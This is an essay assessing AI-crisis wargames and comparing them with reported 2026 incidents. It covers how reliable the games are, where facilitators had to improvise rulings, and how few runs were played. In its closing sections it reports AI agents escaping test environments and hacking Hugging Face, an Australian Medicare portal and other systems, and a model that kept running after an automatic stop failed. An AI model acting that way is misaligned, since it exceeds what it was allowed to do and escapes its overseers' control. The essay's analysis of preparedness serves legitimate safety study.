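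The 73% is also far above the real record, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. SIGNAL's players were more willing to use them partly because the game had a last round, after which nobody could retaliate. Excluding that round lowers the figures to about 61% without the extra weapons and 66% with them, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but even 61% is much higher than the real rate. A randomised experiment can accurately measure how a weapon affects these players' choices and still give a very unrealistic picture of how often anyone would use it.

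Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that wargames have "ecological validity", meaning that people behave in them much as they do in reality. Their reasons are that players become immersed in the game, interact with one another and face the consequences of their choices, and that some players resemble real decision-makers. They still advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction.

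Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, replies that a game which reveals why people act as they do should help predict, at least probabilistically, what they will do. She also doubts that players who know no city will be destroyed can think like leaders who fear that one might be. Both points seem right. If faster attribution made cooperation more common in a well-run experiment, we would have a reason to expect it to do the same in a real crisis, but little evidence of how common cooperation would be.

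### Officials, students and the public

SIGNAL's players came from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small jobs and other convenient sources. Games with more players who had worked in national security had much the same outcomes as the rest. Green's studies also suggest that matching players to roles makes little difference. For the steel investment, eight groups gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the finance and planning roles to people good with numbers. Five of the eight predicted the real decision, as did five of nine groups with randomly assigned roles.

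Two of the groups that role-played the nurses' dispute consisted of people chosen for relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, whereas the student groups typically finished within an hour. Both experienced groups then correctly predicted what the real parties would agree. Two groups are too few to support a firm conclusion, but experienced people may see more to argue about. If so, exercises with students would underestimate how long real negotiators take.

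The political scientist Joshua Kertzer made the widest comparison of leaders and ordinary people, collecting 162 cases in which researchers had tried the same experimental change on both. The two groups reacted differently in only 19 cases, or 12%. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) confirmed the result in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, but found that most of the changes had no clear effect on either group, which would make the two look alike. Among the 30 cases where leaders clearly reacted, the public reacted differently in 19.

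That 63% probably overstates the gap. Some of the cases chosen because leaders reacted strongly will be ones where they did so by chance, and the public would be unlikely to show the same chance result. Ordinary people seem able to stand in for officials on many questions, but nobody yet knows which ones. Senior officials may have classified knowledge or a sense of responsibility that matters only for particular decisions, and whether to use nuclear weapons appears to be one of them.

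### Restraint in Cold War games

Senior American officials often played out nuclear crises in games during the Cold War, and many of the records are now public. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses these records to study why players decided against nuclear attacks. According to *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), the records cover 26 games from 1958 to 1972, and the officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates in similar games in the 1960s.

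Some of these officials also faced real crises. McGeorge Bundy, national security advisor to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took part in games and in crises where nuclear weapons might have been used. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who had played games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

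The players' restraint matches their conduct in office, but no leader used nuclear weapons in those years, so any method that always predicted restraint would have a perfect score. Some scenarios may also have given players little reason to consider nuclear weapons. Ludvik points out that the published description of one game consists of little more than the words "Poland crisis", and that NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed resistance in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. A game called DETEX is better evidence because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe as possible. The American team still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

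The players' reasons may be more useful than their choices. They mentioned fear of retaliation or escalation in 12 games, the lack of any military need in 9, damage to their country's reputation in 8, ethics in 3, and precedent in 1. Ludvik finds about a quarter of these classifications debatable, but even a recount that favored ethics would probably leave it well behind fear of retaliation.

If officials held back mainly because they feared retaliation, a rogue AI could weaken that fear. Officials who order a cyberattack on infected computers in another country may see the AI as their target and worry less about how that country's government will respond. They would probably be more careful about using the high-altitude nuclear detonations that Vermeer examined.

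Some nuclear scenarios show less restraint. *Politically Unthinkable* (2024) examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that designers should include political obstacles to it seen in real crises. Writers of rogue-AI scenarios could make the same mistake if they describe only what a shutdown would do to the AI and leave out the hospital directors, investors and foreign ministers who would call the president to try to stop the shutdown.

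### Warnings about Vietnam

Some wargames have correctly predicted a disaster but had very little effect. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes the Sigma games, which the Pentagon held from 1962 to 1967. Each took almost 1,000 hours to design and run, and the players included Bundy and General Curtis LeMay. Although the scenarios, rules and players changed, the games repeatedly showed that bombing North Vietnam would not force it to give in and that the United States would be drawn into a long and costly war.

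The games correctly predicted both that the United States would bomb North Vietnam and that the bombing would fail. The American team turned to bombing in every game, as the real government did, so the players were a good guide to American decisions. The bombing failed in the games because the opposing team and the adjudicators believed that North Vietnam could absorb enormous damage. They knew something about guerrilla wars and about North Vietnam, but adjudicators in a rogue-AI exercise have no such knowledge to rely on.

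The games did change some minds. CIA director John McCone and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, recorded that they had lost confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as biased or useless. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

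Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Before the government split up the state generator in 1999, the company had its executives play the managers of the competing companies. The players behaved so differently from how the executives thought the market should work that the company ignored the exercise. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

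These stories are remembered because the games were right. Historians are much less likely to write about an exercise that wrongly predicted a disaster and that officials wisely ignored. The stories show that leaders can reject a correct warning, but not that leaders should believe every wargame's prediction.

### Pandemic exercises and COVID-19

Three American exercises simulated a pandemic in the two years before COVID-19. In May 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Clade X, in which former officials and a serving member of Congress played advisers to the US president after the release of an engineered virus. The US health department ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies and 12 states, using a scenario in which travellers brought a new influenza strain from China. In October 2019 Johns Hopkins and its partners held Event 201, in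 which 15 leaders from business, government and public health discussed a fictional new coronavirus.

The exercises predicted well how institutions would fail. The draft after-action report on Crimson Contagion described confusion about which federal agency was in charge, states that did not know how to request supplies, and too little domestic capacity to make protective equipment. In the real response a few months later, leadership shifted from the health department to the vice president, and then FEMA, the federal emergency agency, took over much of the coordination. States bid against one another for masks and ventilators. Event 201 also correctly predicted that false information would spread widely.

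The pandemic exercises did worse on technical matters. In Event 201's scenario, no vaccine could be available in the first year, but Britain authorised one in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. None of the exercises centred on a failure of testing, yet in February 2020 faulty test kits left American officials unable to tell how far the virus had spread. Event 201's scenario also included 65 million deaths within 18 months, whereas the World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths over 2020 and 2021. Johns Hopkins said in January 2020 that the scenario's death toll was not a prediction.

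There is little sign that the warnings improved preparation much, though two of the exercises came too late for a fair test. The Crimson Contagion draft dates from October 2019, and no government could have built mask factories by the following February. But the United States was already short of masks, because it had used up much of its reserve during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not fully replaced it. Officials could learn from another exercise that they needed more masks, but they would still need the money to buy them.

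### How far a rogue AI departs from these cases

Findings about institutions are the most likely to apply to a real incident, because many of the same departments would respond to a rogue AI, with the same uncertain lines of authority. Players in Robot Insurgency doubted that the government could switch off infected machines, and European officials depended on a company for the facts. Both weaknesses already exist. A government can check for them now, for example by asking each agency who would be in charge and comparing the answers.

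Predictions about who would join forces have less support. Green's results suggest that players on opposing sides can often reach the decision real opponents would, but those players knew who their opponents were. A rogue-AI crisis may also require several decisions in a row, each depending on the last. Suppose an exercise has a 62% chance of correctly predicting each of three decisions: whom Washington blames, what it then offers Beijing, and how Beijing replies. If the errors are independent, the exercise gets all three right only 24% of the time (0.62³).

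Role-playing the AI is a further difficulty, because nobody has experience of rogue AIs comparable to their experience of people. A student playing a union negotiator probably draws, without noticing, on a lifetime of seeing what people want and how they argue. A person playing a rogue AI can show the other players what it is like to face an intelligent opponent, but the accuracy of role-play in disputes between people is not evidence that their portrayal of the AI is realistic.

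Evidence is scarcest on broken agreements and delay. Green's forecasts covered only the decision, so they did not test whether the parties kept to it. They did not test timing either, because the organisers decided how long the players had. A researcher could fill part of this gap by disguising past arms-control agreements and industrial disputes, as Green disguised his cases, then asking players to continue past the signing and recording who defects and when. Until someone does, a claim that rivals would break a shutdown agreement within weeks depends on the players and rules of the exercise that produced it.

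## How rules, players and small samples shape the results

In a rogue-AI exercise, one character is supposed to be smarter than anyone who could play it, a problem that role-plays of strikes and border disputes don't have. Rogue-AI exercises also share weaknesses with other games. The designers decide important facts in advance, the players are often unlike the people they represent, and nobody loses anything real.

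### Playing a mind cleverer than any player

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler points out that the AI he was playing should soon have become smarter than he was. If talking a general into revealing a password takes superhuman persuasion, a human player can't act it out. The player can only say that the AI tries, and the facilitator has to decide whether it succeeds.

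If the facilitator lets the AI succeed only when its player can explain how, the AI is limited to human ideas and the exercise may understate the danger. If the facilitator grants success because the AI is superhuman, the exercise may overstate the danger, since some feats could be impossible for any mind. For example, a general the AI calls might just hang up. Small differences in generosity compound over several steps. If an AI needs five successes in a row to escape and the facilitator gives each a 90% chance, it escapes 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 70% for each step, it escapes only 17% of the time.

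Organisers can reply that people often know who will win without knowing how. A beginner can confidently predict losing to a chess grandmaster but cannot predict the grandmaster's moves. That confidence is justified because skill decides the result in chess, whereas in noughts and crosses a careful child can always draw against a perfect player. Nobody knows which game a contest between governments and an escaped AI would resemble more, and the answer may differ between tasks such as finding software flaws and taking over factories.

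Designers can at least give the AI's players some advantages. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019) reports on a US Army War College conference where two dozen officers and civilian experts looked for ways to represent military AI in a game. One side could get more players or more time on a chess clock. It could also see the current map while its opponents saw the previous turn's, and have its orders take effect immediately while theirs were delayed. Another option was to let that side post the board online and collect hundreds of suggested moves. A reader of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* similarly proposed having an online audience play a rogue AI together.

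These methods make a team faster and better informed, but its ideas are still human. Even after many games, players can fail to think of something a human opponent later does. In the 1920s and 1930s, the US Naval War College ran more than 100 games about a possible war with Japan, and Admiral Nimitz later said that only the kamikaze tactics had come as a surprise.

Organisers could also give the role to a language model and replace it as better ones appear, as the conference suggested for military games. A model may find moves that a tired volunteer would miss. It would still be weaker than the superintelligence it has to play in a scenario's later turns, and its safety training might keep it from fully playing a hostile AI.

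How well someone plays the AI matters more for claims about who would win than for claims about how people would respond. The players in Robot Insurgency needed only a believable attack to realise that they would treat China and a rogue AI in incompatible ways.

### Improvised rulings

One participant disliked the hurried rulings in both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, The Endgame also gave teams no resources to spend, so they could simply declare that they had released a new model or launched a cyberattack. Players could not tell whether the game master would let them build chip factories in Texas, or whether doing so would take up their whole turn.

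Uncertainty about how the facilitator will rule can distort the results even when every ruling is sensible. A government team that expects the facilitator to reject a same-day shutdown may not propose one, and an observer could mistake its silence for reluctance to order a shutdown.

The designer who wrote about The Endgame would make each action use up some of a team's chip production, infrastructure, computing power, talent or capital. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, warns, however, that rigid teaching games may simplify a conflict unrealistically and lead players to concentrate on the rules instead of the subject. Some seminars at the college have tried a simpler exercise in which language models speed up adjudication. The program described in *Snow Globe* (2025), an article published by the CIA, can respond to any move a player makes.

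An AI model has no better basis than a facilitator for judging what a superintelligence could do, but it can rule on the same move many times. Organisers could submit a disputed move to a model 100 times and to ten facilitators separately, then publish how often the move succeeded in each set of rulings. If the facilitators split five to five, readers would know that the result of the run had depended on a guess.

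### Facts the players cannot change

RAND decided in advance how far the agents would spread in Robot Insurgency, and the AI Futures Project decided how fast the AI in its exercise would improve. If players conclude that they acted too late, that is partly a result of these choices.

The designer of the proposed successor to The Endgame would build in an even stronger tendency. The AI would start weak and grow until it was virtually unstoppable unless the whole world united against it. The designer thinks an even contest from the first turn would be boring, and wants the game to be fun as well as a source of data. Under one possible scoring system, everyone else loses if the AI wins, but human teams can still win by sabotaging each other. Players would then have a reason to contain the AI while cheating their partners, and the scoring would explain such behavior as well as any theory about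 governments.

Designers have to assume some starting conditions, just as a fire drill assumes a fire. Their results apply only under those conditions, such as which powers experienced officials want if an AI has already spread this far. People misreport the results when they leave the conditions out. If eight runs in ten end in disaster but the scenario has only a 5% chance of happening, it adds 4 percentage points to the overall risk of disaster, not 80.

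Organisers can test how much a fact they have fixed affects the results by varying it between groups. In the second turn, one group might learn that the agents have reached 100 machines, another 10,000 and another a million. If only the last group thinks an effective response is nearly impossible, its pessimism comes from the number in its briefing. If all three groups think so, their pessimism probably has more to do with what governments lack.

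### Who plays, and who plays China

RAND found some of its players through recommendations from people it had already invited and from its own AI policy experts. Intelligence Rising spread by word of mouth. Both methods tend to recruit people who know each other and think alike. The funding comes from similar circles. Smith and colleagues say their funding sources include gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have also supported work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but people who consider rogue AI a fantasy are unlikely to fund or take part in an exercise about it.

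Running a game more times does not correct for unrepresentative players. Suppose 80% of people who already worry about AI would support a drastic shutdown, but only 40% of others would. If three-quarters of the players are worried, 70% of players will support it. If only a tenth of a real cabinet is worried, 44% of the cabinet will. With the same recruitment, a thousand runs would still give a figure close to 70%.

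In a real crisis, governments would probably call many of the specialists who play these games, so their views are worth knowing. But a finance minister who had never heard of the problem would also take part. Organisers could ask players before each run how likely they think a loss of control is, then compare the decisions of worried and unworried players.

China is harder to simulate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The players also tended to be young, well educated and affluent. Using a language model instead of human players, as Wolfe did for Russia, replaces the players' assumptions with those in the prompt and the training text.

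Westerners who play China plausibly may still draw realistic decisions from an American team, because real officials in Washington would also be guessing how Beijing would act. But their play cannot show whether Beijing would accept what the American team offers.

### Decisions without real losses

In the test of The Endgame, three people played the public. After two rounds of complaining and worrying, they decided to attempt a coup against the US government. They had little else to do and, unlike real citizens, did not risk prison or death.

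Players suffer no real losses, which could bias results in both directions. They may deploy an unsafe AI more recklessly than a company would, and the refusal to postpone deployment in Intelligence Rising may have come more easily for this reason. They may also accept drastic precautions more readily, because a player who turns off half the country's data centres does not lose a job or hear from the families of hospital patients. The international shutdown in the AI Futures Project's Washington run may therefore have been easier to agree on than a real one. Assuming that real leaders would be more careful does not correct for this bias, because closing the data centres and keeping them open could both seem careful.

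Researchers writing in War on the Rocks point out that decisions have consequences within a game, which arguably makes it more realistic than a survey. Organisers can also raise the stakes a little by paying players according to how their country fares, having them defend their decisions to hostile journalists, or bringing the same people back for several runs so that a broken promise damages their reputation. A few hundred dollars matters far less than a city, but if even that changed what players did, organisers would have good reason to distrust results from games with no stakes.

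### What four runs or 43 games can show

All four Robot Insurgency groups said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. If 47% of all similar groups would say so, the chance that four independent groups all would is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard (a one-sided 95% bound), the result therefore rules out only rates below about 47%, so slightly more than half of similar groups might not call cooperation vital.

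| Runs that all gave the same result | The true rate could be as low as | Exceptions could be as common as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 43 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team postponed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. If each game counts as one opportunity, teams could still postpone deployment in up to about 7% of similar games. The facilitators offered the choice in almost every game rather than all 43, so the figure is slightly higher.

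The limit rises further because the games were not independent. Three people facilitated all of them, and one facilitator's way of describing the choice may have discouraged caution every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of games per facilitator, about 14, and r measures how alike one facilitator's games are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If r were only 0.1, the 43 games would count as about 18 independent ones, and postponement could occur in up to 15% of games. If r were 1, they would count as three, and the limit would be 63%. All the games also had much the same rules, so no calculation based on these games alone can show what different rules would have produced.

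Analysts identified RAND's themes after reading the notes, which could also explain why the runs agreed. If there were 20 possible themes, each with an even chance of coming up in any run, the chance that at least one would come up in all four is 72%. But Smith and colleagues report at least seven themes that did, and luck would produce only one or two. The agenda better explains some of them. It included who was responsible, how to prevent more attacks and whether to shut down digital systems, and all four groups discussed these. A back channel to China was not on the agenda, so agreement on that is more informative.

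These limits matter less for RAND's purposes. RAND plans to judge which policies are best only after many more runs of each scenario. The War on the Rocks researchers note that even a game played once or twice can show how and why players make decisions. One run can also reveal that nobody knows who can order a shutdown. But a few runs can miss a problem. An issue that one group in four would notice has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of never coming up in four runs. Only one Robot Insurgency group mentioned that the AI might have compromised the telephone network, so RAND could easily have missed it.

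### The runs nobody has read about

RAND's three after-action reports cover only 20 of its hundreds of runs, and those 20 may not be typical. If RAND was more likely to write up scenarios that produced clear or dramatic results, the reports would overstate how united players are.

Suppose an organisation runs nine scenarios four times each, and every group is as likely to favour cooperation as to oppose it. There is a 44% chance that all four groups favour cooperation in at least one scenario. If the organisation published only that scenario, readers would see unanimous support for cooperation, although opinion was evenly divided.

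RAND does not seem to be doing this. In the Two Moonshots report, Predd and colleagues describe a split over China, and in the Viral Uplift report, Shenk and colleagues describe arguments that players never settled. Girven announced in October 2025 that more reports would follow, and eventually a comparison across scenarios. Writing reports takes time, and some officials may have taken part on condition that RAND kept their session private. But readers cannot tell how typical the 20 runs are. A public list of every run, with its date, scenario, number of players and main recommendation, would help a lot without naming anyone.

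### Rehearsals as evidence of the threat

In October 2026, Curi reported that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), a longtime critic of cyberattack scenarios, argues that this follows a script people have used in cybersecurity debates for thirty years. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. News media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it.

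Lawson was criticising the companies, but RAND's AGI exercises come from the same tradition. In the scenario of a RAND "Day After" study published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Lawson notes that in the war with Iran that began in 2026, cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. The study was meant to guide investment in security research, not to predict what Iran would do, so one wrong guess doesn't discredit the method. It does show how little we can learn about the future from a detailed scenario.

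Lawson is right that treating a rehearsal as evidence of danger is circular. RAND's designers could have written the same attack into Robot Insurgency whether its real probability was 1% or 50%. Seeing players struggle with it therefore shouldn't change a reader's estimate of that probability, though it may reasonably lower the reader's opinion of how well the government would cope. Executives know their own models, so their fears may be some evidence of danger, but a rehearsal adds nothing to that evidence.

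The criticism about panic partly fits Robot Insurgency. Two groups discussed the public's reaction, and in the first turn they concentrated on preventing a panic that might interfere with their response. *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, an earlier essay by Lawson, argues from the sociology of disasters that scenarios of this kind are unrealistic. Sociologists have generally found that mass panic is rare and that people in a disaster tend to help one another. Ministers who expect panic may hold back a warning that would let hospitals disconnect in time. By the second turn, though, the RAND players were also considering how civilians could help.

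Lawson also compares such exercises to marketing and says the companies' scenarios are aimed at Congress. The Army War College conference on simulating AI is a clear example of a game meant to persuade. Its organisers hoped to interest senior leaders in military AI, and one participant told Breaking Defense that once those leaders saw it, "the money will follow".

Before Lawson wrote, OpenAI had already told Curi that its scenarios were meant to help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. Girven had written a year earlier that RAND's goal was "not prediction but preparedness". Lawson accepts that planning is indispensable and credits political scientists with making wargames more systematic.

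Deciding how much to prepare still requires some estimate of how likely the disaster is. If a $1 billion programme would prevent $200 billion of damage, it is worth the money only if the disaster has at least a 0.5% chance of happening. That threshold is low, which helps the organisers' case. But a government choosing between this programme and one for pandemics needs to compare the probabilities of the two disasters, and the exercises cannot provide them.

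### A better design

An exercise meant to test whether rivals would cooperate needs separate teams for Washington, Beijing and at least one company in each country, in different rooms and with different information. Before the first run, the organisers would publish the rules, including the odds they assign to the AI's most important moves. Readers who thought the odds were wrong could say so before knowing the results.

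The organisers would also vary the scenario at random. One coin toss could decide whether investigators identify the rogue AI on the first day or after a week, and another could decide whether the two governments already have a hotline.

This takes many runs. Suppose the governments cooperate in 80% of runs with early identification and 50% with late identification. The organisers would need about 39 runs of each version, or 78 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. The same 78 runs could also test the hotline, since half of each group would have one. With 12 players and two hours a run, they would take about 1,900 player-hours. RAND's first 52 runs took more than 1,400, so this is feasible, although games with several teams would probably have to last longer.

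During play, each team would write down its decision, the time and its reasons before learning what the others had done. Comparing public promises with private orders would show who defected, and the times would show which decisions delayed a team. Wolfe reports that the organisers of the NATO game recorded everything the human players and the AI produced.

Organisers and outside experts would also register forecasts before the first run. If they expected cooperation in 90% of runs and saw it in 50%, they would have learned something about the players. A survey of the experts might have been enough if they predicted every result correctly. Organisers would also register the main questions, so that no one could pick the most striking theme afterwards and present it as what the exercise was designed to test.

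Some officials would refuse to take part in a recorded game, though publishing each team's choices without names might reassure them. Many randomised runs would make the variation in two-sided games manageable, but would be expensive. The Beijing team would also need Chinese players. Chinese experts have already joined a role-play about a faulty weapon during unofficial talks with Americans, so a first version could use the same format, with a rogue AI and two fictional countries.

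## Real incidents of 2026 set against the exercises

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing broke into computers they had no permission to use. The companies could still switch the agents off, so none of the incidents was the kind of loss of control that the exercises portray. But the people involved, much like players, had to work out who was responsible, whom to warn and whether to stop work, and they had real jobs and reputations to lose.

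### Who knew what, and when

The most severe case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack without the safeguards used in its public products. Agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack and told law enforcement. It made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), blaming an autonomous AI agent system without naming its owner.

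OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. An internal monitoring alert went off on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website, but this was not yet known. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August, but told the government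 only on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for security tip-offs. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

In the weeks after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, and Google made a similar disclosure in September. Anthropic's Claude got into four companies' systems and Google's Gemini got into three. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and Meta cases differed because the companies had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake, so the models did not have to escape.

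On 20 September yet another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and sent queries to a public chatbot.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Government agency emailed 10 September; public told in late September |
| Hugging Face | Mainly 8–13 July | 20 July | Attack made public 16 July; OpenAI named itself 21 July |
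| September escape | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 25 September |

### Naming the attacker

Players in Robot Insurgency could not settle on a response until they knew who was attacking. In the Hugging Face case, five days passed between the victim's public notice and OpenAI's admission, close to the one-week gap in RAND's scenario. Unlike the players, Hugging Face could tell within days that an AI agent was responsible, but it couldn't tell whose agent it was.

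The agents' own developer identified itself as responsible, which is not how attribution would work between hostile states. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies had to compare notes, and although they were on good terms, their first public accounts described different routes into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Friendly companies can sort out such a discrepancy over a few weeks, but if it appeared between an American account and a Chinese one, either government could take it as a sign that the other was lying.

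No government appears to have blamed a rival state during those five days. Joshi would have predicted this, based on his side of the argument with NonZero about accidental war. But the victim was a company and nobody was hurt, so no president was under pressure to retaliate before the facts were known.

The case also bears on whether to shut down every AI during a crisis, a question that divided players in several exercises. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved attack code. The team switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers. A general shutdown of AI would have removed that tool too. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the filters. A government could arrange the same access for its investigators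 in advance.

### How long warnings took to arrive

In the exercises, governments lose time arguing over whether they face a crisis and how to respond. The Australian government, by contrast, spent most of the delay unaware that anything had happened.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI had not documented the breach. For another 29, the company knew about it but had not told the government. The last nine days passed between OpenAI's email to the government and the prime minister's office hearing the news. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning and sat unread for almost 36 hours, until the agency that runs Medicare did its daily check of the inbox. Staff confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday, after a weekend.

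Stricter reporting rules could have removed most of the last 38 days of the delay, but not the first 54, which passed because nobody at OpenAI was looking for a breach. The company found it only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. A hotline would have made little difference before 12 August because nobody had anything to report.

Australian officials, like the European officials in the RAND Europe exercises, depended on a developer for the facts. Australia's own systems had not flagged the intrusion in twelve weeks, and the first assurance about patients' records came from OpenAI, whose agent had broken in. Officials could check part of the company's account themselves, and did so in five days, but they were slow to ask for the rest. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, yet the agency did not contact the company for details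 until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September without mentioning the breach. This resembles the behaviour of the American companies in Intelligence Rising that hid things from their government, but it could also be ordinary slowness. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a full account, as many careful investigators would, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If companies had to report within days, however incomplete their findings, anyone could tell whether a report was late without judging the company's motives.

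Warnings also failed to spread within OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. An exercise would probably miss this kind of delay because the two or three people playing a company sit at the same table and quickly learn what the others know.

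OpenAI also does not appear to have warned its rivals in May or June, when they could have checked their own tests. The companies mostly went public after the incidents were over. This still did some good, because each disclosure gave the others a reason to search their own records.

Outsiders sometimes found evidence without any developer's help. The evaluation firm Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it. Governments may therefore depend less on developers than the European officials feared, at least when an agent leaves traces on the public internet.

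### A company that stopped

No team in the race games postponed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, but OpenAI postponed work twice in 2026 while its rivals carried on. In late July it halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed Astra, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack but might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI paused work again after the September escape.

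So a leading company will sometimes pause with a rival close behind, but OpenAI's choice was much easier than the one in the games. Its first pause lasted two weeks, while a team in Intelligence Rising that held back its AI had to wait at least one turn, which represents two years. If a company leads its rival by three months (an invented figure), a two-week pause uses up about 15% of that lead, and a two-year wait is eight times as long as the lead itself. OpenAI was also not about to win a final prize, so its pauses are closer to the ones some players made earlier in the game, before AGI. Those earlier pauses now look more realistic than the facilitators supposed, but no real incident has tested whether a company would refuse to wait at the very end, as players did.

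OpenAI also faced pressures that players in the exercises do not. Players have no staff who can resign, whereas more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom and was quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's internal rules also committed it to pausing development once a model reached a "critical" level of risk, and it acted when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level (Fortune, 2026). This gives some support to the European officials' wish to agree on crisis thresholds in advance.

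Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more powerful than it could control. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, but OpenAI's pause did not become a joint one. Race games suggest that agreeing on a joint pause is the hardest step.

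Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes from the September escape that the improvements OpenAI made during the first pause were insufficient. Detection time had fallen from more than a week to 15 minutes. But the system that should have stopped the run automatically failed, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's August rules expected staff to pause a run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false.

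Two and a half hours is much faster than the months the shutdown took in the AI Futures Project's Washington run, but it may still be too slow. An AI that doubled its copies every half hour would have had 32 times as many by the time the run stopped. OpenAI also had to stop only one run on its own computers, without help from another company or government.

### A warning that rivals gave together

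On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acted together on a threat other than a rogue AI. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and said the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies also brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

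The European officials had disagreed over how widely to share threat intelligence. The two companies compromised by advising everyone to upgrade but sharing the details with only a small circle. The United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery. Nothing published appears to show whether the United States also briefed China.

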